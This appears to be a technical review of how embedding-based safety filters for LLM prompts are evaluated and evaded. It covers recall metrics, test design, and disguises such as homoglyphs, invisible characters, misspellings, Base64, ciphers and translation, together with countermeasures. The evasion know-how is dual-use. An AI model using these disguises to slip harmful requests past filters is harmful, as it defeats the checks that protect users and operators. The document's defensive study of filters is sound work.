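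This also happened with detectors other than MTK. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors of this type on four LLMs. With false positives limited to 5%, 11 of the 16 combinations had at least one sizeable family with an AUC of 0.85 or more and recall below 20%. With a 1% limit, no combination caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families, although the average AUC was as high as 0.962. Sentence-embedding screens might do better or worse, but they can also have a high AUC and low recall, because the same arithmetic applies.

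### Displacement and matched pairs

An evaluator can isolate the effect of a disguise by applying the same transformation to every attack in a set and comparing each attack with its transformed version. Comparing recall across attack families does not isolate this effect, because the disguised attacks may also differ from the others in subject or length.

Displacement measures how far the transformation moves the vector. For embeddings of length 1 it is the cosine

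δ(x) = f(x) · f(T(x))

so a low value means a large move. If the original attack x is in the codebook, the transformed version scores at least δ(x), so a filter with a threshold no higher than δ(x) is certain to catch it. With a higher threshold the filter may still catch it through another entry, but nothing guarantees that.

The guarantee weakens quickly when the codebook contains a similar attack but not the original. If the original has a cosine of 0.9 with the stored attack (an angle of about 26°) and the transformed version has a cosine of 0.775 with the original (about 39°), the two angles add up to 65° in the worst case. The transformed version then has a cosine of 0.42 with the stored attack, which is too low for most thresholds.

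*Prototype Transformer* (2026), a paper on language-model design, reports the average cosine between ordinary sentences and their altered versions. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the average was 0.775 for typos and 0.983 for punctuation changes, though both changed only about one character. Replacing a word with a synonym changed about six characters and gave 0.828. The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to how far the vector moves. The sample sentences are only a few words long, and a single typo would probably matter less in a long prompt.

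Raw displacements from different embedders are not comparable, since unrelated texts already average about 0.04 on this MiniLM model and 0.72 on the large E5 model. A displacement of 0.775 would leave a text fairly close to the original on the first and hardly closer than an unrelated text on the second. A simple correction is to rescale δ so that unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones 1:

δ′ = (δ − m) / (1 − m)

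where m is the average cosine of unrelated texts. The two results are then 0.77 and 0.20.

Displacement does not say whether the filter's decision changes, so the evaluator also needs the fall in recall on the same pairs. Let b be the number of pairs in which the filter catches only the original, and c the number in which it catches only the transformed version. With n pairs, the fall is

Δ = (b − c) / n

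Pairs with the same outcome for both versions cancel out. In an invented example with 200 pairs, b = 34 and c = 4, so recall falls by 15 percentage points. The standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, or 2.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 21 points.

Tehabsim and colleagues made such a comparison with 850 harmful requests, each with and without a machine-generated suffix. At the 5% limit on Llama-3, MTK caught 96.9% of the plain requests and 0.7% of those with a suffix. On Mistral it caught more than 99% of both. On Vicuna it caught only 1.8% of the requests with a suffix, nearly as few as on Llama-3, but it also caught only 6.7% of the plain ones, so removing the suffix would have helped very little.

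An evaluator who saves each model's decision on every prompt, not just the totals, can later count joint misses from the same data. Joint misses are attacks that every model in the ensemble lets through.

### Designing the test

A test for blind spots should withhold entire attack families from the codebook or training data, because results on new examples of a familiar family are weak evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar ones. Withholding only one dataset may not be enough. When Fomin withheld two datasets of harmful requests one at a time, the classifier caught 71.1% of the withheld requests, but it caught only 44.6% when both were withheld together.

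A withheld family can also be easy to detect because it resembles the families used in training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an average recall of 99.98% on four families, each withheld in turn, with no false positives. All four aimed to extract an application's hidden instructions, so training on three of them may have given the detector most of what it needed to detect the fourth. Reporting each withheld family's similarity to the nearest stored attack would help readers judge how new it was.

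Near-duplicates cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. Comparing embeddings is an unreliable way to find them, because an embedder with a representation problem will not match a disguised copy to its original. It is safer to record where each prompt came from. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) keeps every paraphrase and disguised version of a source prompt on the same side of the train-test split.

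The harmless prompts should resemble the attacks in subject. Shire and Kim collected 1,472 harmless prompts about security, hidden instructions and related topics. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on the ordinary test set wrongly flagged about a third of the prompts that came from public collections. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also combines injections with harmless prompts that contain attack-like wording. These sets overstate the FPR of a general service, so the evaluator should report results on them alongside results on ordinary traffic.

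A test that includes disguised attacks should also include harmless prompts with the same disguise. When Akhi added 24 examples to the training data, recall on attacks in unfamiliar encodings rose from 23.3% to 96.0%, but the share of harmless encoded prompts that the classifier let through fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The classifier had learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of attack, which a test with only plain harmless prompts would not have revealed.

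The evaluator should fix the threshold before looking at the test results, using harmless prompts from outside the test set. A threshold chosen on the test set is fitted to that set's quirks, which makes recall look higher than it will be in use. The threshold also depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used to set it. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for a 5% FPR on Dolly, a collection of neatly written instructions, the FPR on prompts from real users was between 11.6% and 27.2%. In Alanova and colleagues' English tests, the threshold that kept the FPR at about 1% was 0.79 on one dataset and 0.60 on another, with the same embedder and codebook. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation with a single threshold at a low FPR, no duplicates across datasets, and tests on datasets withheld from training.

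Finally, a transformed attack must still work. A prompt scrambled until no model can read it will be less similar to the codebook, but letting it through does no harm. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) therefore calculates its input miss rate only on prompts confirmed to work as jailbreaks. Tehabsim and colleagues count detected prompts whether or not each would have succeeded, so some of the suffix attacks that MTK missed may have been ineffective. Whether an attack works depends on the LLM behind the filter, and a more capable model may read a disguised prompt that an older one could not, so an evaluator should repeat the check for working jailbreaks whenever the operator changes the model.

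### What a clean result proves

A family with no misses may still have a substantial miss rate if the sample is small. If the true miss rate is p and the attacks are independent, the chance of no misses in n attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a filter catches all 60 attacks in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 4.9%, so it could still miss about one attack in twenty. The bound is close to 3/n for reasonably large samples of n attacks, and the evaluator needs 299 attacks without a miss to bring it below 1%.

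Samples of this size are common. The public test set on which Akhi compared four classifiers contains 60 injections. The best classifier, which its developers had trained on another part of the same dataset, caught 59, so its true miss rate could be as high as 7.7%. Small samples also limit estimates of the false-positive rate (FPR). The benchmark JailbreakBench has 100 harmless prompts, so each prompt changes the measured FPR by one percentage point, and a filter that blocks none of them could still have a true FPR of 3%.

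Variants of the same prompt are not independent. Sixty disguised attacks made from five original requests may carry little more information than five attacks, for which the upper bound on the miss rate after no misses is 45%. The evaluator can allow for this with a bootstrap that draws whole groups of related prompts from the test set at random, with repetition, and recalculates recall on each of many such samples. Shire and Kim draw individual prompts, so their intervals may be too narrow where the test set contains several paraphrases of one request.

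### Attack success after filtering

Many studies report the attack success rate as well as recall. *SelfGrader* (2026) defines it as the share of all jailbreak attempts that get past both the filter and the LLM's own refusals. With N attempts, of which P pass the filter and H produce a harmful answer,

attack success rate = H / N

Some studies divide by P instead, which changes the meaning. Alanova and colleagues machine-translated 500 attacks into Russian and sent them to the model Qwen3-4B. Without a filter, 214 succeeded, or 42.8%. With the filter, 8 attacks passed and 5 of those succeeded, so the published rate rose to 62.5%. As a share of all 500 attempts, the rate fell to 1%. Alanova and colleagues point out this problem and recommend the absolute reduction as the better measure.

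The same effect can reverse a comparison between two filters. Suppose that, out of the same 500 attacks, one filter lets through 100, of which 20 succeed, and another lets through 10, of which 5 succeed. The second filter looks worse if we divide successes by the prompts that passed (50% versus 20%), but better if we divide by all attempts (1% versus 4%).

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why such comparisons fail. A success rate estimates a quantity for some population of attacks, and two rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Dividing by the number of prompts that passed creates this kind of mismatch, because each filter passes a different population of prompts.

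A low attack success rate can also come with many false positives. Alanova and colleagues' filter let through only 8 of the 500 Russian attacks, which means it caught 98.4%. At 1% FPR it caught about 22% of such attacks, and in another of their tests it caught only 82% at a threshold that blocked 44% of harmless prompts. The filter in the success-rate test therefore probably blocked about half of harmless prompts, or more.

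Judging whether an attack succeeded is another source of error, because the judge is often an LLM that can refuse to grade harmful text. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the judge refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly where the attack had succeeded. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have understated the attack success rate against each defence by 7 to 9 percentage points.

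Attack success rate depends on both the filter and the LLM, so it cannot replace recall for finding a filter's blind spots. With no filter, Qwen3-4B produced a harmful answer to only 14 of the 500 English attacks. A filter that missed all 500 would have had an attack success rate of 2.8%, and the operator would have noticed its failures only after switching to a more compliant model.

### Results on unpublished attacks

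Another weakness of public benchmarks is that developers may have trained on them, directly or through copies. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which are LLMs trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The test combined prompts from public datasets with 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall result, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. WildGuard-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 87.1% to 41.5%.

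These figures are accuracies, and the public set included about 500 harmless prompts while the new set had only 10. The mixture could in principle have caused the drop, but Young's other numbers rule that out. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 767. It classified 49 new prompts correctly, of which between 39 and 49 were harmful. Its recall was therefore about 90% on the public attacks and between 29% and 36% on the new ones. (The prompt counts by source add up to 1,545, against a stated total of 1,445, but the discrepancy is among the harmless prompts and does not affect this calculation.)

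IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, which Young considers the best generalisation of the ten models. But the drop is within the margin of error for the new prompts, about 8 points. The model's score also had less room to fall, since it caught only half of all the harmful prompts and wrongly blocked a third of the harmless ones.

The cause of the large drops is less certain. The models may have done worse on the new, unpublished prompts because they had trained on the public benchmarks, though Young acknowledges that this is unproven. The new prompts also differed in style. Young wrote them to probe for weaknesses, and 75 of the 145 presented the request as research or business. An experiment could test the two explanations by adding new prompts in the old direct style and rewriting public ones with a professional pretext. If the models did well on the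 new direct prompts and badly on the rewritten public ones, the pretext would be the main cause.

Young did not test sentence-embedding filters, but the benchmark problem is most direct for a filter with a codebook of public attacks, because the codebook may contain the test prompts themselves. The filter's operator can at least search the codebook for those prompts, whereas operators can seldom search a guardrail model's training data.

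## Disguised characters and encoded text

A capable LLM can often read a request after an attacker has swapped its letters, misspelt its words or encoded it. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) built 1,000 working examples for each of five attack types that disguise text this way, all aimed at extracting an application's hidden instructions. The embedder that screens the prompt is usually much smaller than the LLM it protects and handles unusual spelling less well. It may give the disguised text a vector far from the original's, which produces a representation miss.

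### How a changed letter moves the vector

The tokenizer, which splits the text into tokens, has single tokens only for strings that were common in a large collection of text, so it breaks a disguised word into several. The misspelling "musuem", for example, might become "mus", "ue" and "m". These pieces occur in many unrelated words, so their starting vectors carry little meaning, and the encoder has to infer the word from its context.

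Each broken word also adds tokens, which increases its weight in the pooled average. Suppose a ten-word prompt has one token per word, and a disguise breaks four of the words into three fragments each. The prompt now has 6 intact tokens and 12 fragments, so the fragments make up two thirds of the average. If all the token vectors had equal length, the intact ones kept the original direction, and the fragments pointed at right angles to it, the new average would have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the old one. The real drop should be smaller, because the encoder recovers some of the meaning from the surrounding words.

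Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, tested nine widely used embedders on corrupted text. One test replaced each character with a random one with 10% probability, and another deleted each word with the same probability. They then measured how well the embedders' similarity scores for pairs of sentences still correlated with human ratings. The embedders kept 87 to 89% of their original correlation when words were deleted, but only 51 to 63% when characters were replaced.

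The character-noise test is more severe than the word-deletion test. A five-letter word has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of staying unchanged under character noise, so about four such words in ten change, while the other test deletes only one word in ten. But comparing the effects of single edits also supports the explanation. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, depending on the tokenizer, while deleting one word altered 1.0 to 1.7.

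Tao and colleagues also trained a model that reads single characters, so that no word can break into fragments. At 10% character noise, it kept 70% of its performance on clean text, while three models with ordinary tokenizers and the same training kept 49 to 55%. Fragmentation therefore seems to cause a good part, but not all, of the loss.

Tokenizers split the same word differently. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) found in *How Long Is a Piece of String?* that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes 4 to 9 tokens, depending on the tokenizer. Accordingly, embedders with the same tokenizer lost similar amounts of accuracy under character noise in Tao and colleagues' tests. The relative spread between models was 14.2% across all nine, but 5.6% and 8.6% within two groups whose members shared a tokenizer. This is a reason to suspect that embedders with the same tokenizer fail on the same prompts,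 though similar average losses do not prove it.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, assigns different numbers to the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", although they look the same in most fonts. *Data interference* (2025), a study of errors in text collections, calls such pairs homoglyphs. A tokenizer works from the numbers, so replacing one letter with a homoglyph can break a common word into rare pieces or turn it into a marker for unknown text. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found that homoglyphs made a classifier of AI-written text much less reliable, probably for this reason.

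Invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces, can break up a word in the same way. Some tokenizers delete these characters before splitting the text, so the vector does not change. Visible symbols can also cause problems. *EmoRAG* (2025) reports that a single rare emoticon can distort the embedding of a search query.

The usual fix is Unicode normalisation, which converts different encodings of the same text into one. The standard defines four forms. All four unify fully equivalent encodings, such as "é" stored as one character and "é" stored as a plain "e" plus an accent. Two also replace stylistic variants, such as the extra-wide letters used in East Asian typesetting, with ordinary letters.

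None of the four Unicode normalisation forms merges the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic "а", because Unicode treats them as separate letters. To match such look-alikes, a filter needs the list in a companion standard, UTS #39. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) uses 18 Latin–Cyrillic pairs from that list that are identical in common system fonts, and standard normalisation alone would leave all of them unchanged.

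Converting every look-alike letter to Latin would garble an ordinary Russian prompt, so a filter should limit the conversion to words that mix alphabets. Removing invisible characters can also damage text, because Persian and several Indian scripts use some of them to control how letters join. The filter can avoid this damage by cleaning a copy for screening and sending the user's original to the LLM.

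Another approach avoids character numbers. *Pixel-KWS* (2026), a system that finds typed keywords in speech, encodes a picture of each keyword, so letters that look alike produce similar input.

### Misspelling and random capitals

Unicode normalisation leaves misspelt text unchanged because the text consists of ordinary characters. Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, tested how five commercial embedders handle such text. They altered long documents without changing the meaning by deleting every tenth character, replacing four of the vowels with digits, or capitalising a quarter of the characters at random. They also made versions with a different meaning, for example by shuffling the words. A good embedder should place the misspelt versions closest to the original, followed by a summary and then the shuffled versions.

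The resulting robustness scores ranged from 0.011 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to 0.319 for Google's gemini-embedding-001. They are hard to interpret because an embedder that largely ignores word order gets a lower score even if it handles misspelling perfectly. Goel and colleagues also define the score in the main text as the share of documents for which all three comparisons are correct, but in the appendix as the average of three separate shares.

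The appendix is probably correct, because many of the best scores on individual datasets are close to one third, the average expected if one comparison nearly always succeeded and the other two nearly always failed. If so, the three shares for text-embedding-3-small add up to 0.033, which means that for at least 96% of the documents, one or more of the misspelt versions was no closer to the original than a summary was. The documents were hundreds or thousands of words long, so length offers little protection when the disguise covers the whole text.

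Altered capitals are the easiest of these changes to undo. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) found that they hurt embedders whose tokenizers distinguish "apple" from "Apple" and had little or no effect on the others. An operator with a case-sensitive embedder can lowercase both the prompt and the codebook before embedding them.

Misspellings are harder to handle. Tao and colleagues recommend spell-checking for embedding-based search, but a spell-checker can also wrongly change product names, code and foreign words, so a filter should score both the original and the corrected text. They also added noisy text to an embedder's training data. This raised the share of performance it kept at 10% character noise from 52% to 59%, so most of the loss remained.

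A larger embedder may not solve the problem either. *When Claims Evolve* found that embedders built from LLMs handled typos typical of social media better. But in Tao and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter e5-mistral-7b lost accuracy faster under random character noise than any of the nine smaller embedders. This is probably because the model saw many common typos in training but few random substitutions.

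Heavy misspelling also makes a request harder for the target LLM. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), Qwen models' scores on a set of mathematics problems fell from about 40 with clean text to about 27 at a typo rate of 70%.

### Base64 and other full encodings

Base64 is a common way to send files through systems that accept only text. It writes each group of three bytes as four characters from a set of 64. The word "cat" becomes "Y2F0", but with a space in front it becomes "IGNhdA==", because the letters fall into different groups. A word therefore has several encodings with little in common, and an embedder can get almost no meaning from their fragments. Adding encoded attacks to the codebook would probably help only against close copies of those attacks.

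Base64 has no secret key, so a filter can reverse it exactly. The filter looks for long runs of Base64 characters, decodes them and embeds the result if it is readable text. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests of Reflex-Guard, decoding raised recall on Base64 attacks from 7% to 100%.

The filter should delete invisible characters, then decode the prompt, then normalise the result. If it converts the prompt to lower case first, it can no longer decode Base64, which distinguishes capital from small letters. The filter should also screen the original text, since a prompt may combine plain and encoded parts. Each extra version gives a harmless prompt another chance to exceed the threshold, so the operator has to set the threshold using each prompt's highest score across all versions.

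*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested such disguises on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Harmful requests in Base64 succeeded in 0.4% of cases on average, and requests in a simple letter-shift cipher never did. Requests with the vowels removed succeeded in 3.5% of cases, and in 9% on Llama 3. The models may have refused some of the encoded requests and failed to decode others. The rates may be higher on larger models, which can generally decode more.

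Decoding works only if the filter can reverse the encoding. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) describes a technique that keeps instructions encrypted until after screening. An input filter then has nothing to compare with its codebook.

### Whether disguised prompts land among harmless ones

*On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks* (Mashaido and Das, 2026) argues that some disguised prompts are embedded among harmless ones, even when a classifier appears almost perfect. Without this overlap, a disguised attack embedded far from the codebook could still be easy to detect, because disguised prompts would have a region of their own.

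Mashaido and Das generated 10,000 examples for each of four classes. The clean class contained template sentences filled with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The prefix and suffix classes added a whole or partial instruction before or after such a sentence. For the obfuscated class, a program applied random combinations of look-alike letters, invisible characters, stray punctuation or emoji, and fragments of instructions. They then trained three models of the BERT family, DistilBERT, BERT-Base and BERT-Medium, to tell the four classes apart. All three were 99.3 or 99.4% accurate.

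For DistilBERT they also measured the straight-line distances between the prompts' vectors:

| Classes compared | Mean distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and clean | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| Clean and prefix | 25.79 | 0.17 |
| Clean and suffix | 25.65 | 0.23 |
| Clean and obfuscated | 24.34 | 4.51 |
| Obfuscated and obfuscated | 3.33 | 6.23 |

The closest pair of clean and obfuscated prompts was 1.02 apart, less than the average distance between two clean prompts. Mashaido and Das call this overlap "latent embedding collapse". They conclude that high accuracy can hide a fragile representation and that larger models do not solve the problem.

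The minimum shows that at least one obfuscated prompt lies among the clean ones, but not how many do. Two classes of 10,000 prompts form 100 million pairs, and a single outlier can set the minimum. Adding prompts can lower the minimum but never raise it, so it also depends on sample size.

The other distances allow a better estimate. Suppose that a share q of the obfuscated prompts lies inside the clean cluster, at the usual distance of 1.71 from clean prompts, and that the rest lie at a distance D. The published mean and standard deviation then give

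1.71 q + D (1 − q) = 24.34
(D − 1.71) √(q (1 − q)) = 4.51

The solution is q ≈ 0.04 and D ≈ 25.2, so about 96% of the obfuscated prompts are roughly as far from the clean ones as the prefix and suffix classes are. The same q also accounts for the last row of the table, since it gives a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 6.2 if prompts in the same cluster are about 1.6 apart.

Many of the remaining 4% may be the classifier's mistakes. DistilBERT misclassified 0.7% of all prompts, and if every mistake fell in the obfuscated class, the mistakes would make up 2.8% of that class. Mashaido and Das state that the overlap also occurs when the prediction is correct, but they do not count such cases.

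Another possible explanation is that the program, which applied its changes at random, left some "obfuscated" sentences unchanged. Those would be clean sentences with the wrong label, which no classifier could get right. This would explain why all three models stopped at almost the same accuracy, but it remains a conjecture because Mashaido and Das do not give the probability of each change.

The result is also weak evidence about ordinary sentence embedders, because training on the four labels pushed the classes apart. A general-purpose embedder without that training could show more overlap or less. The template sentences were not real attacks, and the study did not test whether an LLM would follow the instruction fragments. The claim about larger models is based on two-dimensional plots, and the study gives no distances for the other two models. A more direct test would use matched pairs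 of working attacks, an unmodified embedder, and a fixed false-positive rate.

### Detecting a disguise from token lengths

A filter can detect a disguise without reading it, because the disguise itself breaks the text into short tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan of the software company JFrog turned this into a filter, described in *Broken-Token* (2025). It computes

c = number of characters / number of tokens

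and flags the prompt if c is below a threshold. In their example, an English passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher shifts every letter by three places, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters each.

The method works because a tokenizer's vocabulary is in effect a list of strings common in ordinary text. Enciphered text contains few of them, regardless of the cipher or the message. The filter therefore needs no key and no examples of attacks, and it uses little computing power. But it cannot distinguish a harmful message from a harmless one in the same code.

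Zychlinski and Kainan took about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each in five ways: Base64, binary digits, reversed text, a letter-shift cipher and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. They then chose the best threshold for each of four tokenizers.

| Tokenizer | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy on all prompts | Approximate FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
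| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% |

The last column is inferred from their results for single encodings. With each tokenizer, accuracy was the same for four of the five encodings, which suggests that the filter caught every prompt in those encodings and made errors only on plain prompts. Each comparison had equal numbers of plain and encoded prompts, so an accuracy of 99.6% would then imply an FPR of about 0.8%. Reversed text was slightly harder to detect.

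The thresholds were chosen and tested on the same prompts, but fitting one number to about 120,000 prompts should cause little bias. A change in traffic matters more, because these tokenizers also split Chinese and Arabic into short tokens. If the traffic included text in those languages, the filter could no longer reliably tell it from encoded English.

Zychlinski and Kainan's remedy is to run a second tokenizer, from the older model GPT-2, which often needs several tokens for one Chinese or Arabic character. Each of those tokens yields at least one character when decoded separately, so the combined output is longer than the original text. For plain or encoded English, the two lengths are equal. The second tokenizer can thus identify legitimate text in other scripts, but they did not examine enciphered Chinese or Arabic.

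They give no FPR for program code, but Roberts and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Of the eight kinds of text they measured, Python code and English essays had the most characters per token, so ordinary source code should cause few false positives. Emoji had the fewest, at almost a tenth of the figure for code and essays on most tokenizers.

Encryption keys, file checksums and compressed web scripts are more likely to trigger the filter because they are full of random-looking strings. *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious software packages, explains that such strings contain few familiar patterns and so split into more tokens. Developers have good reasons to paste this kind of text into prompts, so a service for programmers should decode flagged text or send it to a slower check before blocking it.

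Averaging can also hide a short encoded passage in a long plain one. With the token counts from the 613-character example, about half of a mixed prompt would have to be in cipher before GPT-4o's average fell below 2.92. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore suggest checking short windows of text, such as five tokens at a time, and report that the filter works on inputs of about three tokens. A 500-token prompt has 496 five-token windows, and each could trigger a false positive. Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate the method with one example but do not measure its false-positive rate.

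A characters-per-token threshold would probably also miss lightly disguised prompts. The leetspeak test replaced every letter that had a substitute, and the study did not include look-alike or invisible characters. Roberts and colleagues found that characters per token fall steadily as more characters in a text change, so a prompt with only a few altered letters would probably stay above the threshold. Normalisation and spelling correction are better suited to such prompts.

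Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, is an older way to detect abnormal input. Using three small models, Zychlinski and Kainan found that perplexity separated plain from encoded prompts less clearly than token length did. It also requires running a model on every prompt. Neither measure detects an attack written in normal prose. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 tests with fluent jailbreaks, 346 of which succeeded.

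## Attacks written in other languages

A translated attack contains no strange characters, broken words or encoded text, so normalisation, spell-checking and decoding do not change it. The LLM behind the filter can often follow a request in Russian or Arabic as easily as one in English, but many filters store only English attacks. Such a filter catches a translated attack only if its embedder places the translation close to a stored English attack.

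### How embedders learn to match translations

Developers teach embedders to match sentences across languages by training them on pairs of translated sentences, an approach about a decade old. *Learning Joint Multilingual Sentence Representations with Neural Machine Translation* (2017) describes sentence vectors learned through machine translation. In one of its sample searches, the French and Spanish sentences closest to the query were the correct translations.

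*Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (Michail, Clematide and Sennrich, 2025) summarises how several current embedders were trained. LaBSE was trained to rank each sentence's true translation above other sentences. A multilingual version of MPNet was trained on translated sentence pairs to match the vectors of an English embedder. The multilingual E5 models were trained on many kinds of multilingual text pairs, then on search data that is largely English.

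A filter needs more than a correct ranking, because it compares the score with a fixed threshold. Suppose an English text a has a German partner p, and all the competing texts tⱼ in its training batch are German too. If every English–German similarity is lower by some amount g than it would be within one language, the contrastive loss becomes

L = −log [ exp((a · p − g) / T) / Σⱼ exp((a · tⱼ − g) / T) ]

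The factor exp(−g/T) cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so this training does not reduce the gap. An embedder can pick out the right translation every time and still score it below the filter's threshold.

*Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of such a gap in search. When all passages in a collection were in one language, the question's language made fairly little difference. The researchers then mixed English passages with their Chinese translations, so that each question had two correct answers. The small model multilingual-e5-base ranked both answers in the top ten for 0.5% of Chinese questions, compared with 63% for BGE-M3, another open embedder.

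Hong and colleagues attribute such failures to a bias toward English passages. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) reports instead that multilingual E5 strongly favors texts in the language of the question. Either bias would make scores depend partly on language, a problem for a filter with a single threshold. Further training on 2,800 English question–passage pairs, with the passages also translated, raised the E5 model's result from 0.5% to 56%, so the gap can be at least partly closed.

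Michail and colleagues tested how precisely embedders match meaning across languages. They used German and French news sentences with known translations. For each translation, GPT-4 wrote four near-misses that were similar in wording but different in meaning. In one near-miss, a party "refuses" its election programme instead of adopting it. The embedder had to place the original sentence closer to its true translation than to any near-miss. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. LaBSE succeeded in 94.4% of cases and the other four embedders in 87.1 to 91.6%.

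German and French are closely related to many other well-documented languages, so these results are probably near the best such embedders can do. But the task is stricter than filtering. A slightly altered attack is often still an attack, so a filter can confuse the two without harm. The errors matter more when the changed word separates a harmful request from a harmless one.

### Distant languages and mixed text

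Alignment tends to be weaker for languages with few translated texts to train on. A language's script can add to the problem, since a tokenizer with little vocabulary for that script breaks words into small fragments.

Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, describe a content filter that the Singapore government uses, which trains a small classifier on embeddings. To choose an embedder, they measured the average cosine between English sentences and their machine translations:

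| Embedder | Malay | Chinese | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake arctic-embed-l-v2.0 | 0.849 | 0.759 | 0.739 |
| Cohere embed-multilingual-v3.0 | 0.809 | 0.740 | 0.696 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.797 | 0.692 | 0.641 |
| Cohere embed-v4.0 | 0.645 | 0.661 | 0.351 |

Tamil has the lowest score in every row. With BGE-M3, an average Tamil translation scores 0.641 against its English original. Alanova and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.66 for this embedder, so a filter using that threshold could miss a Tamil attack even if its codebook contained the English original, unless another entry was closer.

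A trained classifier depends less on raw cosine similarity. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large aligned Tamil with English less well than BGE-M3 did, but the classifier built on it had a higher F1 on a Tamil test (66.6% versus 51.0%). A trained classifier can still fail, as the one built on Cohere's embed-v4.0 did on Tamil, with an F1 of 3.8%.

Tan and colleagues also had native speakers write test cases. The finished filter correctly classified 85.5% of the Chinese cases and 79.5% of the Malay, but only 40.7% of the Tamil. Labeling every Tamil case unsafe would have been right 67% of the time. The cases covered subjects such as hate speech and self-harm, so recall on Tamil prompt injections could be different.

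Many people mix languages within a sentence. Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, includes words from Chinese and Malay. When Tan and colleagues trained their classifier only on public English datasets, its average F1 on local text was 45.3%. It was 80.3% when they used real Singaporean comments in training.

Romanised text may be even harder to screen. People often type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters, with no standard spelling, while translated training texts mostly use the standard script. An embedder would then split the text into unfamiliar fragments, much as it does with misspelt English. This is conjecture, because direct tests of romanised attacks on embedding filters are hard to find.

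### A codebook of English attacks against translated prompts

Alanova and colleagues ran the fullest test of a codebook screen across languages. They kept their 13,811 English attacks fixed and translated test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, once with Google Translate and once with M2M100, a small open translation model, without correcting the results. They compared the embedders BGE-M3, multilingual-e5-large and jina-embeddings-v3.

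The prompts came from four datasets. One was prompt-injection-safety, whose training portion had supplied the codebook. Safe-guard-prompt-injection, or Safe-Guard for short, contains mostly templated attacks. The other two were JailbreakBench and the content-safety dataset Aegis. With BGE-M3, recall at about 1% FPR was as follows:

| Dataset | English | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection-safety | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
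| Safe-Guard | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Translation lowered recall on Safe-Guard by 4 to 13 percentage points, but recall differed far more between datasets. On Aegis the filter did slightly better on translations than on English, so language cannot be the main cause of its failure there. It probably failed because many harmful prompts in Aegis, as in JailbreakBench, are plain requests that the codebook was not meant to cover. All three embedders did badly on Aegis. Together they could have found at most 11% of the English attacks, even if no two had caught the same one.

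The choice of embedder mattered more in some languages than in others. On prompt-injection-safety, E5's recall in English was 24.4%, nearly matching BGE-M3's. On M2M100's Chinese translations, E5's recall was 4.8%, compared with 21.6% for BGE-M3.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The threshold for BGE-M3 in English ranged from 0.68 on Safe-Guard to 0.81 on JailbreakBench, so Alanova and colleagues appear to have set it separately for each dataset using the test prompts, which a working filter cannot do.

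The published AUCs contain an inconsistency that affects how harmful translation looks. For M2M100's Russian version of Safe-Guard, one table gives BGE-M3 an AUC of 0.854 and another gives 0.985. The detailed results settle the question. Recall was 82.9% at an FPR of 1.0% and 93.1% at 4.6%, and recall cannot fall as the FPR rises, so the AUC is at least

0.829 × 0.036 + 0.931 × 0.954 = 0.918

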